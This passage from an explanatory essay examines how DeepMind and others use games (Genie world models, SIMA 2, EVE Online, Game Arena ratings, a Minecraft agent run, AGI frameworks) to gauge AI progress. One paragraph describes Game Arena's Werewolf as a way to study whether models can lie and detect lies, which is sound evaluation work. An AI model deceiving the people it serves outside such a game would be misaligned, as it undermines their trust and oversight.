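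Genie 3 was the first version to run in real time. A user types a description, and the model generates a scene and then 24 new frames a second, each computed from the earlier frames and the user's latest action. It stores no map or 3D model of the scene, so when a player walks back to a building, Genie 3 must redraw it to match what it drew before. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that its worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes and that its visual memory reaches back about one minute. Users can also type in events, such as a change of weather, while the world is running.

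Parker-Holder and Fruchter placed a version of SIMA in worlds generated by Genie 3 and gave the agent goals to reach. Genie 3 received the agent's movements but not its goals, so it could not just generate the result the agent was looking for. The SIMA Team later did the same with SIMA 2 in photorealistic streets and landscapes. SIMA 2 could find its way to particular objects there, even though it had trained only in video games and research environments. This initial test of SIMA 2 was qualitative, with no success rate.

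The team then trained SIMA 2 in urban scenes generated by Genie 3, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in generated natural scenes, with tasks such as finding a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the held-out tasks.

A newly generated world is useful as a test because no developer can have trained an agent in it, but failures there are hard to interpret. If a door disappears while the agent is facing away, the agent may fail a task it understood. Genie 3 has a visual memory of about a minute, so it is poorly suited to testing whether an agent remembers something for ten minutes. Errors in the generated world can also make a task too easy, for instance if the agent can walk through a wall. The navigation results are probably fairly reliable, because finding a mushroom in a meadow does not depend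 much on accurate physics. Results from tasks that involve tools, liquids or stacking objects would be much less reliable.

Scoring is a more serious difficulty. A conventional game keeps an exact internal record of where everything is, even if outsiders cannot always read it. Genie 3 produces only pictures, so a person or a model has to judge from them whether the agent succeeded. In the training experiment the judge was Gemini, which was also the basis of the agent. If the task is to find a mushroom and both mistake the same blurry shape for one, the agent is marked as successful. Human raters, such as the five who judged each video in some of SIMA 2's other tests, would be a sensible check. Without that check, the improvement in held-out landscapes is good evidence that training in Genie 3 changes behaviour in the intended direction, but weaker evidence of how capable the agent is.

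*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version of the model on 27 October 2026, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. The new version does not solve these problems. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, limits continuous interaction to around a minute, shorter than the few minutes given for Genie 3. It also says that objects can drift over time and that interactions among several independent agents remain hard to model. The page mentions SIMA only as a future use, and DeepMind has not announced a SIMA 3. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that only selected testers could use the model at launch. Developers can now reach it through Google's programming interface, so outside researchers could build their own test worlds.

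### EVE Online

A world that lasts a minute cannot test whether an agent can carry out a plan over several weeks. SIMA 2 would not be ready for such a test, because it struggles with long tasks and keeps only a short memory of its interactions so that it can react quickly. In 2026, DeepMind partnered with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online, to work on longer-term planning. Thousands of players have shared EVE Online's single simulated universe since 2003, trading, forming alliances and fighting space wars with lasting consequences.

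Moufarek and Bolton hope to study four abilities there. Continual learning means picking up new skills without losing old ones. Memory has to cover periods far longer than a language model's context window, the amount of text or video the model can take in at once. Long-horizon planning could extend over months or years. Multi-agent dynamics include negotiation, competition and trade with many others.

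The research begins on an offline copy of EVE Online, which protects the live players but also removes the people whose alliances and markets make the game hard. The first experiments will need some substitute for those people to test the fourth ability. The programme then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game in which players can change the rules by programming parts of the world. This could become a demanding held-out test, because an agent would have to cope with rules that did not exist when it was trained. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into the live game only once their abilities are mature.

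There are no results yet. When Moufarek and Bolton described the project in August 2026, they reported only one finished product, a Gemini-based guide that answers new players' questions, and gave no scores for any agent playing EVE.

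## What do games show about language models?

DeepMind already has many scores from another project, Game Arena, a public platform where language models play board, card and word games against each other. DeepMind launched it in August 2025 with Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions. The contestants are the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding assistants, including models from Google's rivals.

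The launch announcement, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, describes two weaknesses of tests with fixed questions. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores are too close to show which is better. Models also learn from the internet, where test questions tend to end up, so a right answer may come from memory. Human judges can compare models on fresh questions, but their preferences are subjective. A game has a clear winner, and it gets harder as the opponents improve. Google also made the bolder claim that games provide "a robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence".

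Game Arena opened on 5 August 2025 with a knockout chess tournament among eight models. A knockout is a poor measure of strength because one bad match eliminates a model, so Google planned to base its ranking on a separate contest with over a hundred matches between every pair of models. Google acknowledged that specialised programs such as Stockfish would beat every model in the tournament, so the models had plenty of room to improve at chess.

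Chess players can see the whole board, but the two games Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, poker and Werewolf, hide information from players. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion and votes. Models have to play both roles, which Kelly presents as a safe way to study deception. Researchers can see how well a model lies and detects lies without consequences for anyone outside the game. Because the rules require werewolves to lie, playing one convincingly shows that a model can deceive but doesn't show that it would do so unasked.

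### How the ranking works

By November 2026, Game Arena's overall ranking covered ten games, not including Werewolf. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the games and the rating method. Five are board games with nothing hidden: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. In poker, Dark Hex and Bargaining, each player lacks some information about the other's cards, stones or preferences. In Word Association and the Coin Game, copies of one model play as a team. Word Association resembles the party game Codenames, and in the Coin Game two teammates collect coins without being able to talk.

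The ranking starts from matches between two models. Where the first move or the choice of side could matter, the models play again with the sides swapped and the same random starting conditions. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then gives each contestant a strength γ such that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 three times out of four. The software searches for the strengths that make the actual results most likely. The ratings of two models that have rarely played each other can still be compared, because the models have opponents in common.

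The data include 29,932 poker matches and only 8,838 chess matches, so simply pooling the matches would give poker more than three times the influence of chess. Plomecka and colleagues divide the weight of each match by the number of matches in its game, so every game counts equally, as in the Atari paper.

The last step converts strengths to Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use, with the formula R = 400 log₁₀ γ plus a constant. Only the gap d between two ratings matters, and it gives the stronger side's expected score:

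expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a rating of 424.1, and the second, Gemini 4 Argon, has 361.1. With this 63-point gap, Carbon should score about 59% against Argon (1/(1 + 10^(−63/400)) ≈ 0.59), counting each draw as half a win.

Playing every planned match would be expensive, so a scheduler reduces the number of matches between two models once it is clear which is stronger. It estimates the confidence in that ordering separately for each game. It keeps all the planned matches up to 95% confidence and cuts more of them as confidence rises further, so a plan of 100 matches falls to 78 at 98% confidence and to 48 at 99%. Closely matched pairs played nearly all their planned matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 15% of theirs. In total, 39 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI played 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, at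 a cost of about $1.4 million instead of $3.8 million.

The shortcut seems to lose little accuracy. Plomecka and colleagues tried the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had played every planned match. Using only 24% of the matches, it identified the same top five in all 200 trials. They could not afford the same check for the other nine games.

### Does one rating measure general ability?

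Claude Fable 5.2 is third with 356.1, and its margin of error overlaps with Argon's. GPT-6 Astra is fourth with 313.3. These four models stay on top if any one of the ten games is left out. The rankings are much less consistent lower down and within individual games. The table gives the ranks, out of 39 in each column, that Plomecka and colleagues report for eight of the models.

| Model | Overall rating | Overall rank | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Bargaining | Coin Game |
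|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 1 | 1 | 39 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278.4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248.2 | 8 | 26 | 7 | 30 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 226.3 | 11 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 28 |

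The overall rating assumes that each model has a single strength that holds in every game. Carbon clearly violates this assumption, coming first in six games and last in Dots and Boxes, where players take turns drawing lines to complete squares. Its overall rating gives it an expected score of 59% against Argon, but its chess rating implies about 83% and its Dots and Boxes rating about 3%. Across all the models, the average gap between two opponents is 235 points within a single game but only 92 points in the overall ratings, because strengths in some games offset weaknesses in others. Plomecka and colleagues list the single-strength assumption among their method's limitations.

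GPT-5.5 ranks above the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, but the five-point gap is within the margin of error, and only GPT-5.5 has a poker rating, which is the third best. GPT-6.1 Sol, Carbon, Argon and Fable 5.2 have no poker ratings because the poker results stop in early October.

Claude Opus 5.5's rating is harder to explain. It is 22 points below that of its predecessor, Opus 5, and their margins of error don't overlap. One likely reason is that Opus 5 does far more reasoning before it moves. In Lines of Action, it uses about 23,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per turn, against about 5,000 for Opus 5.5, and its moves cost about four times as much across the ten games. The rating therefore depends partly on how long a model reasons. Reasoning length can't explain everything, though, since Opus 5.5 is much better than Opus 5 at chess with a quarter of the tokens.

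To show what the single number leaves out, Plomecka and colleagues also give each model a skill profile. Fifteen AI researchers who did not co-write the paper rated from 0 to 5 how much each game requires each of six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning about hidden information, social reasoning and language. These skills are separate from the ten cognitive faculties in DeepMind's 2026 framework. Chess scored 4.93 for planning and Word Association 4.56 for language. A model that does well in games with high planning scores gets a high planning score itself.

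Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings in the first release, but Opus 5 won 54 of their 68 matches in four of the board games, while Sol won at poker by 118 to 82 and at Bargaining by 8 to 2, with 12 draws. The profiles therefore rate Opus 5 higher in planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and Sol higher in the other three skills.

Chess does not fit this account, because Sol won all eight of their chess games even though the raters thought chess demands more planning than any other game in the set. This result would be very surprising if planning were one skill that a model carried from game to game. It seems more likely that each game also tests how well the model knows that game. The ratings are also uneven, since only three of the 15 researchers knew Lines of Action or the Coin Game well enough to rate it.

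A score also depends on the harness, the software that shows a language model the state of the game and passes on its moves. In September 2026, eight models re-entered Game Arena with an improved harness, and their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 45.6 to 146.9, a larger gain than Carbon's lead over Argon. Ratings also change as new opponents arrive, but models whose entries had not changed gained at most 19 points, so new opponents can't account for most of the improvement.

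The harness can have an even larger effect on other tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next.

Google's claim of a robust signal is therefore only partly right. Game Arena solves the problem of saturation, because a stronger opponent can always enter, and it separates most pairs of models reliably. But it measures success at ten particular games with a particular harness. The ratings have no human reference point, unlike DQN's Atari scores, and half of the weight goes to board games with no hidden information. The set also has no held-out game. Models can't memorise a whole match, but they can learn a great deal about chess or poker strategy from their training data,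 so a milder form of the leaked-answer problem remains.

### Google as organiser and contestant

Google runs Game Arena and Gemini models hold the top two places, so Kelly's description of the contest as "independent" is hard to accept. Gemini models also led both chess and Werewolf when Kelly wrote in February. Google could gain an advantage without cheating, because its staff choose the games and build the harnesses, and small decisions about either can greatly change a model's ranking. Anthropic's Claude models made the four largest gains from the September upgrade, so the earlier harness had probably been holding a rival's models back.

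Google replies that it has published the code for both the harnesses and the game environments, so anyone can look for unfair treatment. The results don't look rigged, either. GPT-5.5 led the first release of the overall ranking, and Plomecka and colleagues reported that Carbon came last in Dots and Boxes. But publishing the code doesn't show whether these are the right ten games, and few outsiders could spend $1.4 million to repeat the matches. Letting an outside group choose some of the games would answer the objection better.

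### Four agents play Minecraft

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) tested whether language models can pursue a goal for more than a day, rather than for the few dozen moves of a game of Four in a Row. Four agents started in a newly generated Minecraft world with instructions to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. To reach it, players must make tools, collect rare materials in a dangerous second dimension, and find and open a portal to a third.

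Each agent played by writing short programs, such as an instruction to walk to a certain place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters, ran each program and returned text describing the character's position, health, possessions and any errors. The agent never saw the game's screen and wrote its next program from this text. The agents talked through the game's chat and kept shared notes. Their instructions described the goal in one paragraph, gave no strategy and left them to divide the work. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

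Their search for the portal shows what this way of playing makes possible. The portal lies in an underground stronghold, and an item called an Eye of Ender flies toward the nearest stronghold when a player throws it. One agent threw two eyes from different places and recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds. Each flight gave a starting point P and a direction u on the map, and the stronghold should lie where the two lines cross:

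P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂

Each point has two map coordinates, so this gives two equations in two unknowns, the distances t₁ and t₂. The agent's program solved them and gave a location 1.3 kilometres from the team's village. The portal room was 43 metres from that spot. Experienced players use the same method, so the agent did not invent it, but it turned the idea into working code without help.

The fight with the dragon went less well. Ten crystals on top of tall pillars restore the dragon's health, as any Minecraft guide explains. The team opened the portal after about 13 hours, but it took until about 21 hours into the run for one agent to point out that the crystals were keeping the dragon at full health. That agent also worked out that they could reach the crystals by stacking dirt beside each pillar and climbing up. The team destroyed all ten in under five hours, and the dragon died 39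 minutes later. Faldor and colleagues say that Gemini 4 Argon has a great deal of knowledge about Minecraft, so the agents probably had this information all along and failed to use it.

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes the same gap between knowing what to do and doing it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt and after 37,140 turns. The model wrote its own harness, although Kenny had expected success to require one carefully built by hand. A harness written by the model is partly a product of the ability being tested. The Minecraft agents similarly wrote 42 helper functions, on a smaller scale, and reused them in later programs.

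Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Mineflayer and the game's Easy setting made the task easier. Mineflayer gives an agent exact information about which blocks and creatures are nearby, including blocks behind solid rock, and plans routes around obstacles. They consider playing from pixels, as SIMA 2 does, much harder. On Easy, monsters also do less damage. The run is therefore better evidence of long-term programming and teamwork than of perception or skilled control.

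Prior knowledge matters even more for claims about generality. Faldor and colleagues say they tested whether a general-purpose coding agent could turn what it knew about Minecraft into working programs, not whether it could play an unfamiliar game. ARC-AGI-3 tests the latter better because its environments are new to the player. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. At least one language model can therefore learn small unfamiliar games quickly, but the Minecraft run does not show that Gemini 4 Argon can quickly learn a large one.

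Earlier in the autumn, before the Gemini team killed the dragon, one community project did it with a Claude Opus 5 agent that had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and another reported a kill in a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty. Faldor and colleagues add a win in a random world without any game-specific tools beyond the standard library.

They also report only one run, the first they tried, so nobody knows how often the same team would succeed. Luck can matter a lot in Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test by the company Vals AI. GPT-6 Astra had got further than any earlier system when an exploding monster destroyed its bed and the chest with its best equipment. It never recovered its progress and spent several hours growing potatoes. Measuring the Gemini team's success rate would be fairly cheap, since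 the four players' winning run cost about $520 at the model's introductory list price.

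## What do DeepMind's researchers say games reveal about progress toward AGI?

DeepMind's researchers disagree about what success in games means for progress toward AGI. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argues that an agent can become generally intelligent by pursuing reward in a rich enough world. On this view, training in games is a small, early version of the training that could produce AGI. Hassabis values games mainly for developing methods to use in science and the physical world. Legg now gives more weight to tests of human cognitive abilities, which make little use of games.

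### One reward in a rich world

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its related abilities all serve a single purpose, collecting reward. Their example is a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places, remember them, and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal its store. The squirrel doesn't need separate goals for perception, planning, memory and social skill, because avoiding hunger in the forest requires all of these abilities. Even a trivial reward might be enough, such as a point for every round pebble an agent collects. The agent could collect more pebbles by understanding tides, persuading people to help, and eventually starting a company to collect them.

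Silver and colleagues claim that abilities will emerge without being rewarded directly. This is a stronger claim than saying that an agent can learn a particular ability if it is rewarded for it, for instance by getting a reward for each object it names correctly.

Legg and Hutter measured general intelligence across many environments. Silver and colleagues think one is enough if it is sufficiently complex, since an animal's life already contains a huge variety of problems that nobody divides into labelled tasks. On this view, 49 separate Atari games are a poor substitute for a single complex world, and EVE Online comes closer to being one.

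DeepMind's researchers draw their best evidence from Go. Earlier Go research treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and had great trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of these skills together, and its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. In chess, the same algorithm learned about king safety and the mobility of pieces. Silver and colleagues admit that these games are far narrower than the environments animals face, so the step from Go to general intelligence is an extrapolation.

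TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objected that the thesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that Silver and colleagues repeat it rather than offer specific evidence. The charge of vagueness is partly fair. If an agent trained in some game never develops language, a defender can always answer that the game was not rich enough. Silver and colleagues also give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, which matters because DQN needed hundreds of hours for each Atari game. They reply that an agent can learn from more than the reward, for example by predicting what it will observe next, but they leave efficient learning as a challenge for the field.

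Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, disputed a different assumption, that a single number can represent everything an agent should care about. For example, a kitchen robot should keep the room clean and also avoid hurting the children in it. The journal article *Scalar reward is not enough* argues for a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each aim, partly for safety reasons. Silver and colleagues had already said that one number can express a weighted combination of aims, but someone still has to choose the weights.

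In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest that a user could influence that choice through a neural network that turns the user's request into a reward. If the request is to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, then change how much each counts if the user reports being dissatisfied. This would make the reward easier to adjust, but it doesn't fully answer Vamplew and colleagues' objection, because the agent still maximises one number and the network still has to weigh sleep against exercise.

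Reinforcement learning agents matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II, but Silver and Sutton write in the same essay that these agents "did not leap the gap" to reality. A game is a closed problem with one precise reward, while real problems are open-ended and their rewards are often unclear. Language models achieved much greater breadth by learning from human text, but Silver and Sutton argue that the field thereby gave up the ability of systems like AlphaZero to discover knowledge that no human had.

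They want to combine the two, and cite AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system, as an early example. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs derived from human work, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In their view, games showed that learning from experience can go beyond human knowledge, but did not show that it produces generality.

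Both men now pursue the idea elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Three of the colleagues who joined him there had worked with him on AlphaStar. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep learning throughout its life. If they are right, even an excellent game can teach an agent only part of what it needs. DeepMind also continues this line of research, and Moufarek and Bolton place the EVE project within a wider effort to build systems that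 "learn continuously from experience".

### Agents that keep finding something new

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, ask how long a system can go on producing discoveries. The eight researchers, all then at DeepMind, include Schaul, who co-wrote the 2011 proposal to measure intelligence through games, and Parker-Holder, who later worked on Genie 3. They define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who sees a system's products one after another, such as aircraft designs or successive versions of a Go player, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products, and E the expected value. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions.

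- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given product easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the static has nothing more to learn. One that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

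AlphaGo meets both conditions for a human observer. During training it kept finding strategies that could beat even people who had studied its earlier ones, and people who studied its play got better against it. But its discoveries were only about Go, while AdA, the agent that learned new XLand tasks within a few attempts, was broader. AdA's successive versions surprised observers with new skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off, although that version of XLand had 25 billion possible tasks. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of those tasks and the size of the agent's network.

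They count the language models of 2024 as general but not open-ended, because a fixed set of training data eventually offers nothing new. They propose letting such models choose interesting tasks for an agent, perhaps in worlds that a model like Genie generates. They also named planning as an area where language models show their limits, but that example is now dated, since four Gemini agents sustained a plan in Minecraft through 27 hours of play in 2026. The agents mostly followed strategies that players already knew, however, so the run provides little evidence about whether they can keep discovering new ones.

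The argument suggests recording how long an agent keeps learning new skills, as well as how high it scores. A fixed list of games is badly suited to measuring continued learning because a good enough agent will eventually finish it.

### From Go to proteins

Hassabis's case for games is more practical. In a May 2025 post about building a universal AI assistant, he described extending Gemini into a world model that could plan by simulating parts of the world. He presented Genie 2 and the agents that mastered Go and StarCraft as earlier steps in that direction. An assistant or robot with such a model could compare the likely results of several actions before taking one.

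DeepMind's favourite example of a method that moved from games to science is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It earned Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Moufarek and Bolton credit the "spirit of exploration" from the lab's game research and write that AlphaFold "applied these foundations", but they don't name any algorithm that AlphaFold shares with that research.

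The main algorithms were different. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, and it chose moves by searching through possible continuations. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version behind the breakthrough, used supervised learning, with no opponent or reward. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, correcting its predictions against the known shapes, and then added some of its own confident predictions to the training data. This is much closer to training a program to recognise photographs than to training one to play Go.

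DeepMind did carry over experience with large neural networks, and some of its people, from games to AlphaFold. Silver and Oriol Vinyals, who led AlphaStar, co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper with others. Hassabis also carried over a way of choosing problems. In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, he said he looks for an enormous space of possible solutions, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Go and protein structure both fit, so AlphaFold is good evidence for Hassabis's judgement about which problems to attempt, but poor evidence that an agent's skill at games transfers to science.

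Other DeepMind systems are better evidence that algorithms developed for games carry over to science and mathematics. AlphaTensor, from 2022, treats the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game and plays it with a version of AlphaZero. AlphaProof also uses AlphaZero's method of reinforcement learning. In both cases the rules are exact and a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. Game algorithms carry over most clearly where the new problem can itself be set up as a game.

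Hassabis also uses games to point out what current models lack. When Game Arena opened in August 2025, he wrote that language models were not yet very good at games. On a Google podcast that month, he complained that models that could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad still made mistakes in school mathematics, and he called this inconsistency an obstacle to AGI.

He still sees the problem, even though he thinks AGI is much closer. On 16 September 2026, the company opened the DeepMind Institute, a forum for its own and outside researchers (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Legg, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika introduced it with an essay that describes AGI as approaching. The institute's directors conceded that the technology still lacks consistency and creativity, according to the French news report *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind*. Gemini 4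 Carbon's uneven results in Game Arena illustrate the inconsistency.

### Ten faculties and a human yardstick

A single score can hide this kind of unevenness, which DeepMind's AGI frameworks are meant to reveal. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and six colleagues published Levels of AGI, which rates performance and generality separately. Levels of AGI places AlphaGo level with the top 1% of skilled adults and AlphaZero above every human, but classes both as narrow. It classes ChatGPT, a far worse board-game player, as general, but only one level above "no AI". Under this scheme, a system can become the world's best player of one game without getting closer to AGI.

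*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, 2026) describes in more detail how to measure generality. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

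For each faculty, testers would give a system a varied set of held-out tasks, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's score for that faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperformed.

Burnell and colleagues don't let strengths cancel out weaknesses. Suppose a system beats 99% of people on nine faculties but only 20% on learning. Its average is 91%, but their framework would still report a significant weakness because the system falls below the human median on one faculty. Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, lets a high reward in some environments make up for a low one in others.

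The framework's appendix describes dozens of abilities but prescribes no games or other interactive tasks. Games exercise many of these abilities, including using a mouse and keyboard, learning from rewards and punishments, cooperation, negotiation and deception. But they are an awkward fit because Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate one faculty, and most games use several at once. For instance, the Minecraft agents' delay in dealing with the dragon's crystals could have come from a failure of memory, attention, reasoning or metacognition, and the game result alone doesn't show which.

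Researchers can still use a game to find a weakness and narrower tests to explain it. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) call cognitive science only "one important piece of the puzzle". They offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing evaluations: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Playing games such as Werewolf and Minecraft draws heavily on several of these.

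The framework also has the same harness problem as Game Arena. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, and acknowledge that a better harness will then make a model seem more intelligent. They would at least give the human participants the same tools. Applied strictly to the Minecraft run, this rule would require people to play by writing Mineflayer programs, which few Minecraft players could do.

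### Has Legg changed his mind?

In 2007, Legg and Hutter refused to make a list of this kind. Responding to a definition of intelligence signed by 52 experts, which named reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning among other abilities, they argued that intelligence is the effect of such capacities and that a machine might succeed through others that humans lack. They also rejected scores like IQ, which rank an individual within a group, because some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others. The 2026 framework both lists abilities and ranks systems against a human sample. Its percentiles have the weakness Legg and Hutter foresaw, since two systems that outperform everyone in the sample get the same score even if one is far stronger.

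The apparent reversal reflects the two papers' different aims. Legg and Hutter were defining intelligence for any possible agent, and treated building a test as a separate task. Burnell and colleagues want to know how close today's systems are to human abilities. They call their list a starting point, expect some human faculties to matter less for machines, and judge what a system can do regardless of how it does it. The two approaches are also compatible in principle. Legg and Hutter agreed that an agent without planning or reasoning would succeed in fewer environments, so a system that scores low on one of the ten faculties should earn less reward in some environments. The 2026 report on AGI that Legg and Hutter co-wrote still relies on their original definition.

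Legg's approach to testing has changed more. In 2011 he and Veness sampled environments, whereas the 2026 framework samples human abilities. This change may put less emphasis on adapting during a test. Legg and Hutter favoured dynamic tests, in which the subject gets feedback after each problem and has to adapt, and most games work this way. In the 2026 framework, learning is one of ten faculties and among the five for which good tests are scarcest.

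Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks. One way they could do this is to run the same models through both the cognitive tests and a varied set of games. Game Arena's six-skill profiles are a rough first attempt. Martyna Plomecka, the first author of the profiles, also contributed to the cognitive framework. The surprising chess results between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the relationship will not be simple.

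On DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, Legg described his own test for AGI. A system would first have to match typical human performance on a large collection of cognitive tasks. A team would then spend months looking for any cognitive task that ordinary people can do and the system can't. If they found none, Legg would be willing to call the system AGI for practical purposes. This search is closer to the spirit of Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence than the list of ten faculties, because nobody fixes the tasks in advance and the team could try an unfamiliar game. Outside testers have also turned to interactive games. ARC Prize, for example, used static puzzles in its first two ARC-AGI benchmarks and small games without instructions in the third.
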